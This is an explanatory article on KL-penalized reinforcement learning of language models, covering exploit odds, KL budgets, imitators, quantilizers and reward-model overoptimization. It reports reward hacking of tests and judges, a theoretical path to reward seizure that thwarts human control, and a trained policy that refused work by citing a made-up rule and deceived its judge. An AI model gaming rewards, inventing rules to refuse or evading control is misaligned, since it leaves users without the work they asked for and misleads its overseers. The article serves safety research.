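If π0 is uniform over N possible texts instead of pretrained, the KL divergence equals ln N minus the policy's entropy (a measure of how spread out its probability is), so the penalty becomes a bonus for randomness. The optimal policy is then proportional to exp(r/β), which makes texts with equal rewards equally likely. An agent trained from scratch with this bonus would divide its probability between honest solutions and exploits that earn the same reward according to how many texts of each kind exist. If a test suite accepts a thousand times as many hardcoded programs as real solutions, the agent would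 be a thousand times as likely to write a hardcoded program as a real solution. With a pretrained π0, the division depends on how often the base model writes each kind.

### Equally rewarded outputs keep their odds

Dividing the posterior probability of one text, a, by that of another, b, cancels Z:

π*(a) / π*(b) = π0(a) / π0(b) × exp( (r(a) − r(b)) / β )

If the two texts earn the same reward, the exponential is 1 and their odds are the same as in the base model. This *filter property* holds at every β, and it extends to groups of texts if all the texts earn the same reward.

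Take a programming task on which the base model succeeds honestly with probability 0.20, fails with probability 0.7999, and uses an exploit with probability 0.0001. Honest success earns 1 and failure earns 0. The exploit earns either 1, the same as honest work, or 2. The formula then gives these shares of the posterior policy's output:

| β | Honest success (exploit earns 1) | Exploit (earns 1) | Honest success (exploit earns 2) | Exploit (earns 2) |
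|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.5% | 0.020% | 40.4% | 0.055% |
| 0.5 | 64.9% | 0.032% | 64.7% | 0.24% |
| 0.2 | 97.3% | 0.049% | 90.8% | 6.7% |
| 0.1 | 99.9% | 0.050% | 8.3% | 91.7% |
| 0.05 | 99.95% | 0.050% | 0.0004% | 99.9996% |

When the exploit gets a reward of 1, its odds relative to honest success stay at 1 to 2,000 in every row of the table. It becomes up to five times as common as in the base model because failures disappear, and honest success grows by the same factor. However weak the penalty, the exploit's probability never exceeds 0.05%.

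If the exploit earns a reward of 2, one point more than honest success, its odds relative to honest success are multiplied by exp(1/β). That factor is only 2.7 at β = 1, but about 22,000 at β = 0.1, which raises the odds from 1:2,000 to 11:1. The two are equally likely at β = 1/ln 2,000, or about 0.13. The KL penalty gives the same threshold. A policy that always exploits has a KL divergence of 9.2 nats from the prior, compared with 1.6 for one that always succeeds honestly, so the extra point of reward outweighs the penalty on the additional 7.6 nats once β falls below 0.13.

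The extra reward doesn't have to be large. Suppose honest programs pass nine tests out of ten and earn 0.9, while an exploit passes all ten and earns 1. The odds are still about 270 to 1 against the exploit at β = 0.05, but 11 to 1 in its favour at β = 0.01. Partial credit, bonuses for short answers and tests that reject some correct programs can all create reward gaps like this.

The filter property also offers little protection on tasks that the base model almost never solves honestly. Suppose the exploit still has a probability of 0.0001 and earns the same reward as honest success, but honest success now has a probability of only 0.00001. The exploit is then 10 times as likely as honest success at every β. At β = 0.1, it makes up 64% of the posterior policy's output, compared with 0.05% on the easier task. By this calculation, a grader that rewards both equally does the most damage on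 the hardest problems, where honest success is rarest. Real training can depart from the posterior odds in either direction.

### Keeping only the correct answers

Kruszewski and colleagues applied the filter property to RLVR with a score v of 0 or 1. They propose as the ideal target the base model with its incorrect answers removed:

p(y) = π0(y) v(y) / Z

In this case Z is the base model's success rate. Among all policies that always answer correctly, p has the smallest KL divergence from the base model, and it keeps the base model's relative probabilities among correct answers. Korbak and colleagues had described the same construction for a dialogue system that must never curse. The construction removes every text that contains a curse and keeps the relative probabilities of the rest.

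RLVR with a KL penalty aims at a slightly softer target, which includes some incorrect answers. Kruszewski and colleagues proved that this target converges to p as β approaches zero. The distance between the two, measured as total variation (the amount of probability one would have to move to turn one distribution into the other), is

e^(−1/β) (1 − Z) / ( Z + e^(−1/β) (1 − Z) )

This is also the share of failures that remains. In the example where the exploit earns 1, that share is 60% at β = 1 and 0.02% at β = 0.1.

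Models trained this way lose variety even though the target keeps every correct answer, which Kruszewski and colleagues attribute to the direction of the KL divergence. Training minimizes KL(π‖p), which stays small when the trained policy π drops answers that the target p includes. A policy that keeps half of the target's probability and drops the rest has a divergence of only ln 2, or 0.69 nats. This is multiplied by β, so it lowers the objective by 0.069 points at β = 0.1 and 0.0007 at β = 0.001.

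By the same arithmetic, a smaller β gives less protection against exploits. In the example where the exploit earns 1, a policy that uses only the exploit falls short of the optimum by 7.6β. At β = 0.1 that is 0.76 points, a strong deterrent. At β = 0.001, which Kruszewski and colleagues used for two of their comparison methods, it is 0.0076 points. The optimum is still 99.95% honest, but complete exploitation scores almost as well on the objective, so noise or the order in which the model finds its successes could decide where training ends.

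Kruszewski and colleagues trained with *α-divergences* to keep more of the target distribution. This family of measures runs from KL(p‖π) at α = 0 to KL(π‖p) at α = 1. They tested the method on a 7-billion-parameter model that writes proofs in Lean, a language in which a program checks every step. They trained on about 10,000 problems and tested on 200 others, giving each model 256 attempts per problem.

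| Training method | Success rate of a single attempt | Problems solved at least once in 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 55.3% | 86.5% |
| GRPO, no KL penalty | 70.0% | 81.0% |
| GRPO, β = 0.1 | 60.7% | 87.0% |
| α-divergence, α = 0.25 | 62.0% | 88.5% |
| α-divergence, α = 0.999 | 71.7% | 81.5% |

Unpenalized GRPO made single attempts much more reliable, but with 256 attempts, the model solved 11 fewer of the 200 problems than the base model did. Its proofs also used a narrower range of methods, and on one problem it produced 16 identical proofs. With a KL penalty, GRPO kept nearly all of the base model's variety but improved much less on single attempts. The highest scores in the last column differ by only a few problems, which may be noise.

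These results complicate one of the arguments of Korbak and colleagues. They conclude that the KL penalty explains the success of RLHF, because reinforcement learning fails without the penalty, while minimizing a divergence works without reinforcement learning. Unpenalized GRPO did lose variety, as they would expect, but it produced a correct proof on the first attempt more often, which is hardly a failure for someone who wants one good answer.

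Kruszewski and colleagues also conclude that RLVR amplifies behaviour already in the base model and does not create new capabilities. Their proofs support this only in a weak sense. A neural network gives every text some probability, so the target contains every correct answer, including ones that the base model would not write in a billion attempts. They also found that the trained models' solutions were already probable under the base model, but they checked only one problem.

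A proof that passes Lean's checker is a valid proof of the statement, but a program can pass a test suite and still be wrong. A target distribution that keeps every output with a score of 1 therefore also keeps outputs that exploit gaps in the tests. Methods that preserve variety are therefore likely to preserve rare exploits along with rare solutions.

### How strong is the evidence?

In ordinary Bayesian inference, the likelihood comes from a theory of how the evidence arose, whereas in penalized training, developers set the likelihood when they choose the reward and β. The optimum depends only on the ratio r/β, so doubling every reward has the same effect on it as halving β.

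In RLHF, rewards have a natural scale because the reward model's scores imply preference odds of exp(r₁ − r₂) between two responses. With β = 1, the posterior odds are the base model's odds multiplied by the preference odds, which is close to an ordinary Bayesian update. With β = 0.1, the preference odds are raised to the tenth power. If people prefer one response by 2 to 1, training multiplies its odds by 1,024, as if ten independent comparisons had each favoured it by 2 to 1. Human judgments are rarely that decisive, and Korbak and colleagues report that annotators in two RLHF projects agreed with one another only 68% and 72% of the time.

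RLVR has no such scale, and the reward can greatly overstate the evidence a test provides. If a test suite accepts every correct program and 1% of wrong ones, passing it should multiply the odds that a program is correct by 100. With β = 0.05, training multiplies the odds of a passing program against a failing one by 485 million. A pass therefore counts as nearly conclusive evidence, however many wrong programs the tests accept.

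Korbak and colleagues say that the Bayesian view offers little guidance on choosing settings such as β. The prior is also flawed, because base models reproduce the falsehoods and offensive language in their training text. If a bad habit does not affect the reward, the filter property preserves the habit's original odds, just as it does for a good habit.

### The optimum and the path to it

The posterior formula describes the optimum of penalized training, not how training gets there or how close it comes. The Lean experiment suggests that the gap between the trained model and the optimum can be large. At β = 0.1, the posterior policy's odds of success on every problem are about 22,000 times the base model's. If the base model solved a problem once in 256 attempts, the posterior policy would solve it about 99% of the time. The base model solved 86.5% of the test problems at least once, so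 the posterior policy should succeed on roughly 86% of single attempts. The model trained with that penalty succeeded on 60.7%. Part of the difference probably comes from testing on new problems, which requires the network to generalize, and from the short training run of 200 updates.

Rare behaviours widen the gap, and for very rare exploits the posterior can overstate how much exploitation a real run will produce. Those 200 updates used 512 attempts each, about 102,000 in all, so an exploit with a probability of one in 10,000 would turn up about ten times if its frequency did not change. In the example where the exploit earns 2, training would reach the posterior share of 92% at β = 0.1 only if it built on those few sightings until the exploit dominated. If the exploit never appears, training has nothing to reinforce, as Clay and colleagues found when they suppressed a film quotation and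 then rewarded it.

The Bayesian account also does not yet explain a known pattern in RLHF, as Korbak and colleagues admit. In 2022, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic found that expected reward rises during RLHF roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, so doubling the gain in reward requires about four times the divergence.

The posterior formula does produce a square root for small departures. Let σ be the standard deviation of the reward over the base model's texts. When β is large, moving from π0 to π* raises the expected reward by about σ²/β and requires a KL divergence of about σ²/(2β²), so

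gain in reward ≈ σ √( 2 KL(π*‖π0) )

In the example where the exploit earns 1, the formula predicts a gain of 0.19 points at β = 1, and the exact gain is 0.20. But the formula compares the optimal policies for different values of β, while Bai and colleagues compared successive stages of training. A run with a fixed β does not necessarily go through the optimal policies for larger values of β. The approximation also becomes inaccurate once a policy passes nearly every time, because a pass-or-fail reward cannot rise much further.

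## How small a KL budget lets a model leave its demonstrators' behaviour?

A KL penalty or budget keeps a trained policy close to the base model, but the base model only imitates the people who wrote its training text. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, 2025), Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell prove that a policy can stay within a limited KL budget of a good imitator while doing things those people would never do. They also trained a language model that drifted in this way with a budget of 10 to 20 nats.

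### Closeness to the imitator and closeness to people

Unlike ordinary distance, KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality, so a policy can be close to an imitator that is close to people, yet far from the people themselves. Suppose people never take some action, and an imitator matches them except that it gives that action a tiny probability. The divergence from the people to the imitator is then tiny, and a policy that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from it. But the policy's divergence from the people is infinite, because it sometimes takes an action they never take.

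The same thing happens in less extreme cases. Suppose people take an action one time in a million, and the imitator gives it a probability of one in a thousand. The imitator's error is only about 0.001 nats. A policy that always takes the action is 6.9 nats from the imitator and 13.8 nats from the people, so a budget of 7 nats measured from the imitator allows that policy.

Pretraining minimizes KL(human data ‖ model), which barely penalizes a model for giving a little probability to text that people never write. Reinforcement learning then searches for high-reward text wherever the model gives some probability.

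### What a Bayesian imitator cannot rule out

The main theorem in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* shows that in new situations these leftover probabilities can stay almost the same even after the imitator sees more data, so more data does not necessarily make them matter less.

The theorem concerns an ideal imitator that predicts people's actions with the method AIXI uses to predict its environment, a mixture of programs weighted by the Solomonoff prior. The imitator has observed k actions by trusted people. An agent then maximizes a utility function U, such as the sum of its rewards, under a cap on its total KL divergence from the imitator. The cap must hold whatever the agent observes.

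K(x) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes x. An event E is any set of histories, and it is *unprecedented* until the first time it happens. One of the researchers' examples of an event is that the agent's next action will probably send an email to the White House.

Suppose that E happens for the first time now. Then for any value v below the best achievable one, some policy is worth more than v and has a total divergence from the imitator of at most about 0.69Δ nats, where

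Δ = K(U) + K(E) + K(v × ξ(history)) + d

Here ξ(history) is the probability the mixture assigned to everything so far, and d is a constant that accounts for the program's connecting code, which consists of a search tree, Bayes' rule and a few conditional statements. The proof takes six steps.

1. Take any program in the mixture that predicts what the people do.
2. Modify it so that it behaves identically until E happens, then finds and follows a policy worth more than v. The modification adds at most Δ bits.
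3. Each added bit halves a program's weight, so the modified program starts with at least 2^(−Δ) of the original's weight.
4. Until E happens, both programs predict exactly the same actions, so no amount of data can favour one over the other.
5. The same holds for every program in the mixture. When E first happens, modified programs therefore hold at least 2^(−Δ) of the total weight, and the imitator gives the high-value policy's actions at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability that the policy itself gives them.
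6. The logarithm of that ratio is at most Δ ln 2, or about 0.69Δ nats.

The theorem in the 2024 version divides Δ by log 2 instead of multiplying by it, which gives 1.44Δ with natural logarithms. The printed bound is true but looser than the one the proof supports. In bits, log 2 is 1, so both bounds equal Δ.

The result extends the formula ln(1/p) for the KL divergence that a rare behaviour requires, where p is the behaviour's probability under the base model. The proof shows that after a simple new event, p is at least 2^(−Δ) for a high-value policy, even if the people in the training data would never follow that policy.

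An agent can also wait for a particular event before departing from the base model's behaviour. Its divergence is zero while it imitates the base model, so the whole budget is still available when the event occurs. For a language model, a date later than any in its training data is a simple event that is certain to occur. The researchers prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to happen grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Their proof uses events of the form "step T has arrived", since some enormous numbers, such as 10^100, have very short descriptions. But an agent can use only events that occur within its lifetime, and step 10^100 does not.

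### How many nats the theorem needs

A budget of 10 nats covers a Δ of about 14 bits, and 20 nats covers about 29 bits, which is less than four characters of ordinary text. A program for a competent planner is probably longer than that. If the modification took 1,000 bits, the bound would be 693 nats. The theorem therefore implies that the safe budget will hardly grow as the imitator sees more data, but not that an agent with a 20-nat budget will seize control of its reward.

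The term K(v × ξ(history)) complicates this slightly. The modified program has to store a target for its search, and the researchers note that v can be adjusted to make the target a simple number. Rounding to a power of two gives up at most half of the achievable value. If the mixture gave the history a probability of 2^(−10^12), storing that power would take about 50 bits, or 35 nats. The researchers describe the bound as independent of k, but this term can grow roughly as the logarithm of the history's length.

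The theorem poses a safety problem only if getting near-maximal reward is dangerous. The researchers argue that it is, using the classic theory of reward seizure. They consider an agent that could permanently secure maximal reward only by thwarting human control, and is clever enough to realize this. If a harmless policy also came close to the maximum, the theorem would show only that the agent could reach some high-scoring policy within a small KL budget.

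Total variation distance is a worse constraint than KL divergence. A total variation cap of 0.1 lets a policy move 10 percentage points of probability onto an action that people never take. Under such a cap, the only actions that become more likely are provably ones that maximize expected reward, even if the imitation is perfect. A KL cap prevents the policy from taking any action to which the imitator gives zero probability, because the divergence would be infinite.

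### A teacher that stops talking

No one can run the ideal imitator, so the researchers tested part of the argument on Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model. The trained agent wrote the teacher's lines in a conversation, and an unmodified copy of Mixtral wrote the student's. After each student reply, a separate program scored the reply's sentiment from 0 to 1, with higher scores for more positive replies, and the agent received that score as its reward. Each conversation ended at 256 tokens.

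They first tried a constant KL penalty per token, but once the agent found a sufficiently rewarding strategy, the reward outweighed the penalty. When they raised the penalty enough to prevent this, the agent never began to improve. They then built a hard KL cap into the network. Before each token, the network chooses what fraction of its remaining budget to spend, and mixes its own preferences with the base model's probabilities to match that amount. The remaining budget then changes by the log-ratio of the chosen token's probabilities under the two policies.

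Training used PPO for 6 million steps, and the KL budget rose gradually from zero to its final value over the first half. The researchers ran three experiments with a budget of 20 nats and four with 10 nats. They discarded one of the 10-nat agents because it earned far less reward than the others.

With a KL budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student also replied with nothing, which the sentiment program scored as a neutral 0.5. Silence raises the total reward because the agent receives a reward for each reply and empty replies use few tokens. For example, if an ordinary exchange takes 40 tokens and earns 0.9, while a silent one takes 8 tokens and earns 0.5, a conversation has room for six ordinary exchanges, which earn 5.4 in total, or 32 silent ones, which earn 16. The agent also switched from double to single line spacing, which made room for more exchanges.

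Most of the divergence came in the first few replies. Once the transcript contained a run of empty replies, the base model predicted more of them, so continuing the pattern added little divergence. The 10-nat agents used almost their whole budget on switching to empty replies, but could not make them certain or change the spacing.

The researchers then asked GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model, to compare pairs of conversations.

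| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 20-nat agent and base model | 11.3% and 88.7% | 4.0% and 96.0% |
| 10-nat agent and base model | 15.3% and 84.7% | 29.0% and 71.0% |
| 20-nat agent and 10-nat agent | 17.7% and 82.3% | 14.3% and 85.7% |

The 95% confidence intervals range from ±2.2 to ±5.1 percentage points, so the judge's preference for the less optimized teacher is clear in every row. The researchers acknowledge that staying silent with a student is bad teaching but far from catastrophic.

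The researchers think the agent moved further from people than from the base model, because e^10 is about 22,000 and they doubt that even one in 22,000 conversations in the training data has a teacher who stays silent while a student confides in them. They did not inspect that data. The 22,000 figure also strictly applies only to a teacher that is always silent. A policy that fell silent in half of its conversations could stay within 10 nats even if the base model did so in only one in two billion. The 10-nat agents succeeded only moderately, so their behaviour is weaker evidence than the comparison suggests.

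### Why the total matters more than the average per token

For a model that writes one token at a time, the total KL divergence is the expected sum of the divergences at each token. Ten nats spread evenly over 256 tokens is about 0.04 nats per token, which would move a 50–50 choice between two tokens to only about 64–36. If all 10 nats are concentrated on a single token, they can make a one-in-22,000 choice certain, and later tokens then follow from that choice.

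To test this, the researchers retrained their agents on 512-token conversations with the same total budgets, which halved the average per token. The 10-nat agents gave empty replies about as often as before, and the 20-nat agents gave them more often. A longer conversation gives an agent more time to collect reward after the switch to empty replies. The researchers advise developers to consider the total KL divergence rather than the average per token.

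A developer who monitors the average KL per token can miss a switch to an exploit. If a coding agent writes 100,000 tokens in one episode and makes a single switch that takes 20 nats, the average rises by 0.0002 nats per token, which is too little to notice on a chart. Over the same episode, an allowance of 0.04 nats per token adds up to 4,000 nats, and it passes the 693 nats of the thousand-bit planner after about 17,000 tokens.

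A small total KL budget is hard to combine with useful training, however. If the base model solves a task honestly one time in five, making success certain requires 1.6 nats. Doing the same on 100 separate tasks in one episode requires about 160 nats, far more than the 10 to 20 nats the silent teacher needed. The KL needed for honest improvement adds up across tasks, while an exploit that works everywhere may need only one switch in behaviour. A budget large enough for the honest improvement would therefore also allow the switch.

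### What the experiment leaves untested

The researchers argue that an imitator gives meaningful probability to things the demonstrators would never do, that a reinforcement learner can amplify that probability, that policies with near-maximal reward are simple, and that the imitator is especially unlikely to rule out simple behaviour. The experiment supports all of these claims except that policies with near-maximal reward are simple. Silence is simple, and it was probably close to optimal, but only because of how this reward worked. In a task where the best policy is complicated, a small KL budget might preserve the base model's behaviour much better.

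Solomonoff induction is also an idealization. The researchers defend it as a model of extremely careful and open-minded prediction, and argue that if something goes wrong there, we should worry about predictors as they become more careful. But better predictors may also give less probability to behaviour like the silent teacher's in ordinary conversations, where they have plenty of data. The experiment used one base model, trained only a thin layer on top of it and kept six agents, so it cannot show how these effects balance in stronger models.

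The abstract describes all cutting-edge language models as KL-regularized, which is no longer accurate, since some developers now train without a KL term. The theorem applies only to models trained with a KL penalty or budget. The researchers also suggest that their result helps explain overoptimization, in which true reward falls as a policy optimizes a proxy and moves further from its base model.

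### An imitator that asks for help

The researchers' remedy is to measure the divergence from a different imitator, which Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) designed in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*. This imitator keeps a set of plausible models of the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. These probabilities usually add up to less than one, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks the demonstrator what to do.

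Suppose the set contains two models. One assigns probabilities of 0.8, 0.2 and 0 to the demonstrator choosing actions A, B and C, and the other assigns 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The imitator chooses A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.2, never chooses C, and asks for help the remaining 20% of the time.

The parameter α determines which models the imitator treats as plausible. The imitator ranks the models by current weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least α times the total weight of that model and all those ranked above it. If α is less than δ times the prior weight of the true demonstrator, the true demonstrator stays in the plausible set forever with probability at least 1 − δ.

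As long as it does, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the demonstrators would. A policy's divergence from the imitator is therefore at least as large as its divergence from the demonstrators, so a policy within a given KL budget of the imitator is also within that budget of the demonstrators. If the demonstrators would never do something, no policy with a finite budget can do it. The switching programs in the theorem no longer help the agent, because their predictions count only when every other plausible model agrees. The researchers summarize the new principle as "Don't do anything I might never do".

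Cohen, Hutter and Nanda tested their imitator on an invented travel agency, where an employee recommends restaurants to three fussy clients who leave if the recommendations clearly stop matching their tastes. The imitator started with about half a million models of the employee, with α set to 10^(−14). Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it asked for help an average of 487 times per run, and no client left. Clients wanted a recommendation in about three steps out of eight, so it asked for help in about 4% of those steps. The example is far simpler than imitating human writing, and the true employee was always among the models.

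The remedy has several costs:

- Nobody knows how to compute it for a language model. A group of separately trained models could stand in for the plausible set, but the researchers hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the group covers all the relevant possibilities.
- Someone has to choose α without knowing the true demonstrator's prior weight. If that weight is 2^(−100) and δ is 1%, α has to be below about 10^(−32). A smaller α keeps more models, which leads to more disagreement and more requests for help.
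- People have to remain available. The proof guarantees that the cubes of the ask-for-help probabilities have a finite sum over all time. This is compatible with a rate that falls as 1/t^0.4, which would mean about 6,600 requests in the first million steps.
- The agent gives up some ability. The researchers expect "non-catastrophic, decently-superhuman performance" and offer no route beyond that.

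Readers disagreed about how serious the last drawback is. In a LessWrong discussion of *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do*, one commenter objected that the plan works only until someone wants an AI to do what people cannot. Another replied that if we can extrapolate which outcomes deserve a reward, we can probably extrapolate normal behaviour too. The first side's best answer was that we can extrapolate rewards further than behaviour. For example, we can judge that an AI has cured malaria even if we could not have taken the intermediate steps ourselves.

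Another commenter compared the silent teacher to adversarial images, which fool a classifier through changes too small for people to notice. They suggested checking for abnormal text at several scales and penalizing it, for instance in a summary as well as token by token. A conversation in which the teacher never speaks would look strange in a summary.

### Mentors without imitation

Other proposals let the agent maximize reward most of the time and ask a mentor for help only in unfamiliar situations. Cohen and Hutter described such an agent in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020). It asks its mentor less and less often, and its performance approaches at least the mentor's. Its main attraction over an imitator is that it might significantly outperform some mentors, but Cohen and Hutter could give only informal arguments that it would.

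In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) design an agent that believes rewards could fall as low as −L, although real rewards always lie between 0 and 1. After a long run of high rewards, the agent expects that a new strategy could gain it little but might lose it a lot. If L is 100 and the agent currently expects a reward of 0.9, a new strategy that could yield 1 is worth trying only if the agent puts the chance of getting −100 instead below about one in a thousand. When the agent's expected value drops to −1 or less, a mentor takes over.

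Mentors also take control at random times so that the agent can learn from them. The probability that a mentor takes over this way falls from 10% at step 1,000 to 1% at step one million. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent eventually performs at least as well as its best mentor almost all the time. They also prove that its reward-maximizing part never triggers a sufficiently simple event before a mentor has triggered it. This design limits which new situations the agent may enter by itself, rather than how unlike a person it may act, as a KL budget does. Like AIXI, the agent is a mathematical ideal that still needs a practical approximation.

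*Asking for Help Enables Safety Guarantees* (2025) gives a related result for Markov decision processes, the standard mathematical model of tasks in which actions change the situation. It shows that when catastrophe is avoidable, an agent can bring both its average shortfall in reward and its rate of requests to a mentor toward zero.

### Capping every outcome with a quantilizer

A *quantilizer* limits optimization without needing a mentor. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) announced the idea in *New paper* (2015), and its researcher Jessica Taylor developed it in a paper for a 2016 workshop. Her motivating example is a machine that maximizes its stock-market winnings without regard for whether it causes a crash.

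A quantilizer ranks actions by expected reward and samples from the top fraction q of the base distribution. With q = 0.01, a developer could approximate it by drawing 1,000 answers from the base model, scoring them, and submitting one of the best ten at random. *Explained simply quantilizers* says that a smaller q makes the system more effective and riskier.

Because the quantilizer's top fraction has total probability q, no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the base model. This also limits the KL divergence to ln(1/q), which is 4.6 nats when q is 0.01. The cap on each action is much stricter than a KL budget of the same size. If the base model chooses a harmful action one time in a million, the quantilizer chooses it at most one time in 10,000. A policy with a KL budget of 4.6 nats could choose it about 38% of the time, because the budget limits only the average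 log-ratio.

Quantilizers still depend on the base distribution. If an imitator gives a harmful action a thousand times more probability than people do, the quantilizer's cap on that action is a thousand times higher than it would be if the base distribution matched people's behaviour. Quantilizers also lose more capability than a KL budget does, because the cap applies to rare, excellent answers as well as harmful ones. If the base model solves a problem one time in a million, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 solves it at most one time in 10,000.

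The cap also has to apply to a whole episode. A system that quantilizes each token separately with q = 0.96 makes no single token more than about 4% likelier, but over 256 tokens these increases can compound to make a sequence about 35,000 times likelier. A 10-nat KL budget used to make one rare choice certain makes that choice only about 22,000 times likelier.

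## Does a KL penalty protect the true objective when the reward is wrong?

A KL penalty limits how far training can move a policy from the base model, but the direction depends on the proxy reward. If the proxy is wrong in places, a policy can reach the same KL divergence by getting better at its task or by exploiting the errors. Developers usually justify the penalty by arguing that a reward model is most accurate on text similar to its training data, so its scores remain meaningful for a policy that stays near the base model.

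### Gold and proxy rewards

Testing this argument with human judges would be expensive, because they would have to rate many responses at every stage of training. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the judges with a *gold* reward model of 6 billion parameters, whose scores defined the true reward. They used those scores to label 100,000 pairs of responses, and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the labels. They then optimized language models against the proxies and scored the results with the gold model.

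They optimized in two ways, with PPO and with *best-of-n sampling*, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Best-of-n has a KL divergence of ln n − (n − 1)/n from the starting model, or 5.9 nats for n = 1,000. In both cases, the gold score rose and then fell while the proxy score kept climbing. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fit the gold score:

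Best-of-n: R(d) = d (a − b d)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d (a − b ln d)

The constants a and b depend on the proxy. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and returns to zero at e times that distance. By this formula, a policy loses everything it gained once its KL divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak. For best-of-n, the factor is 4. The best-of-n formula, chosen using data up to n = 1,000, correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000, or a KL divergence of 10 nats. The reinforcement learning formula fails near the origin, where its slope is infinite.

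Larger proxy models had a smaller b, so the gold score fell more slowly. More training data also helped, although a proxy trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons was barely better than chance. The only two policy sizes compared, 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, reached their highest gold scores at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. The larger policy started from a higher score but was no less prone to exploiting the proxy's errors.

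Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall in true reward to responses unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers are better in the training data, the proxy learns to favour length. The policy then writes answers longer than any in that data, even though the extra length adds nothing. Independent random noise in the proxy cannot explain the fall, because optimizing the true reward plus such noise still raises the true reward, only more slowly.

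The posterior policy, the optimum of penalized training, also shows this rise and fall. In the earlier programming task, when the rare exploit earns 2 and honest success earns 1, the honest success rate rises as β falls, peaking at 92% at β = 0.22, where the KL divergence is 1.5 nats. At β = 0.1, the honest success rate is only 8%, and the divergence is 8.3 nats.

As 1/β increases, the expected true reward changes at a rate equal to the covariance between the true and proxy rewards over the texts that the posterior policy currently writes. The true reward therefore rises while this covariance is positive and falls once it becomes negative. A proxy that tracks quality well on the base model's texts can stop doing so as 1/β grows and the policy writes different texts.

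### What the penalty changed

Gao and colleagues trained most of their models without a KL penalty, but varied its strength in one experiment. At a given KL divergence, penalized models had higher proxy scores than unpenalized ones but the same gold scores. The penalty only made the gold score level off earlier, which they compare to stopping training early.

The higher proxy scores are consistent with the Bayesian interpretation of penalized training. The posterior policy has the highest proxy reward of any policy with the same KL divergence, so a penalty should help training reach a higher proxy reward at a given divergence. In this experiment, the extra proxy reward did not raise the gold score.

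The researchers warn that this result could be especially sensitive to the settings of the training run. PPO's built-in limit on each update also slows the policy's drift from the starting model, so their experiment tested what an explicit penalty adds to that limit. The built-in limit seemed to cause less overoptimization than the explicit penalty, and they could not explain why.

Stopping early is useful if developers know when to stop. In the lab they can track the gold score, but in practice they have only the proxy score, which keeps rising after the gold score peaks. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) treats this as a problem of choosing the right KL budget for the number of human comparisons used to train the reward model.

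KL divergence is also a poor measure for comparing optimization methods. In the 2022 experiments, the true reward rose and then fell at much larger KL divergences with reinforcement learning than with best-of-n. Gao and colleagues point out that a policy can change in ways unrelated to the reward and still increase its divergence, while a small, targeted change can alter its behaviour substantially.

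Overoptimization also occurs in *direct alignment algorithms*, which train a policy on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without fitting a reward model first. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fits these methods, with about half the error of a quadratic curve. The true reward in that study was how often GPT-4 preferred the policy's responses to reference answers.

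### Language models as judges

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) later applied the gold-and-proxy design to more capable models. Their gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, which scored responses from 0 to 9. They trained smaller judges, Alibaba's Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, to predict these scores, and then used GRPO to train policies to score well with the smaller judges.

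With judges that gave a score directly, most policies eventually got the maximum score of 9 from the judge used in training, while their gold scores collapsed. Larger judges delayed the collapse and allowed a higher peak gold score. Training Llama-3.1-8B with the 14-billion-parameter judge led to similar reward hacking at all five KL penalty weights tested (β = 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1).

This test covers one judge and one policy model, and even its strongest penalty was fairly weak. The GRPO variant it used divides rewards by their standard deviation within each group of eight responses. At β = 0.1, a response one standard deviation above its group's average gets enough reward to offset 10 nats of KL. In the silent-teacher experiment, 10 nats was enough for the agents to change their behaviour. A stronger penalty might have prevented the hacking, but possibly also any improvement.

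Some policies were trained without a KL penalty, using judges that reason before giving a score. Their gold scores kept rising, but they had learned to deceive the gold judge too. When asked for a 350-word essay on habits, one policy refused, cited a platform rule that it had made up, and added a favourable assessment of its own refusal. The researchers inspected more than 100 outputs, and all of them used this strategy. It still worked on the gold judge after they rewrote the judge's instructions to catch it. The same policy beat Gemini 2.0 Flash in about 90% of creative-writing comparisons judged by GPT-4.1. The result also shows a weakness of the whole design, because a gold score can itself become a proxy for quality.

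In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) measured quality with outside benchmarks instead. They trained a 35-billion-parameter model on clinical counselling and creative writing, each with a reward model fitted to human preferences. The reward kept rising, but the benchmark score fell from a peak of 3.69 to 3.37 for counselling and from 58.9 to 54.8 for writing. By the end, about 60% of the counselling replies began with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic".

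Retraining the reward model did not solve the problem. Baldo and colleagues added about 15,000 comparisons targeting the behaviours they had found in counselling, then trained the policy again. The benchmark score rose and fell as before, mostly because of different behaviours. Changing the reward during training helped. Every five steps, another language model examined some of the policy's responses and wrote a penalty for any undesirable pattern that the reward model seemed to favour. The final scores were 3.80 for counselling and 60.5 for writing. This method can only penalize a pattern after it appears.

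### Errors with heavy tails

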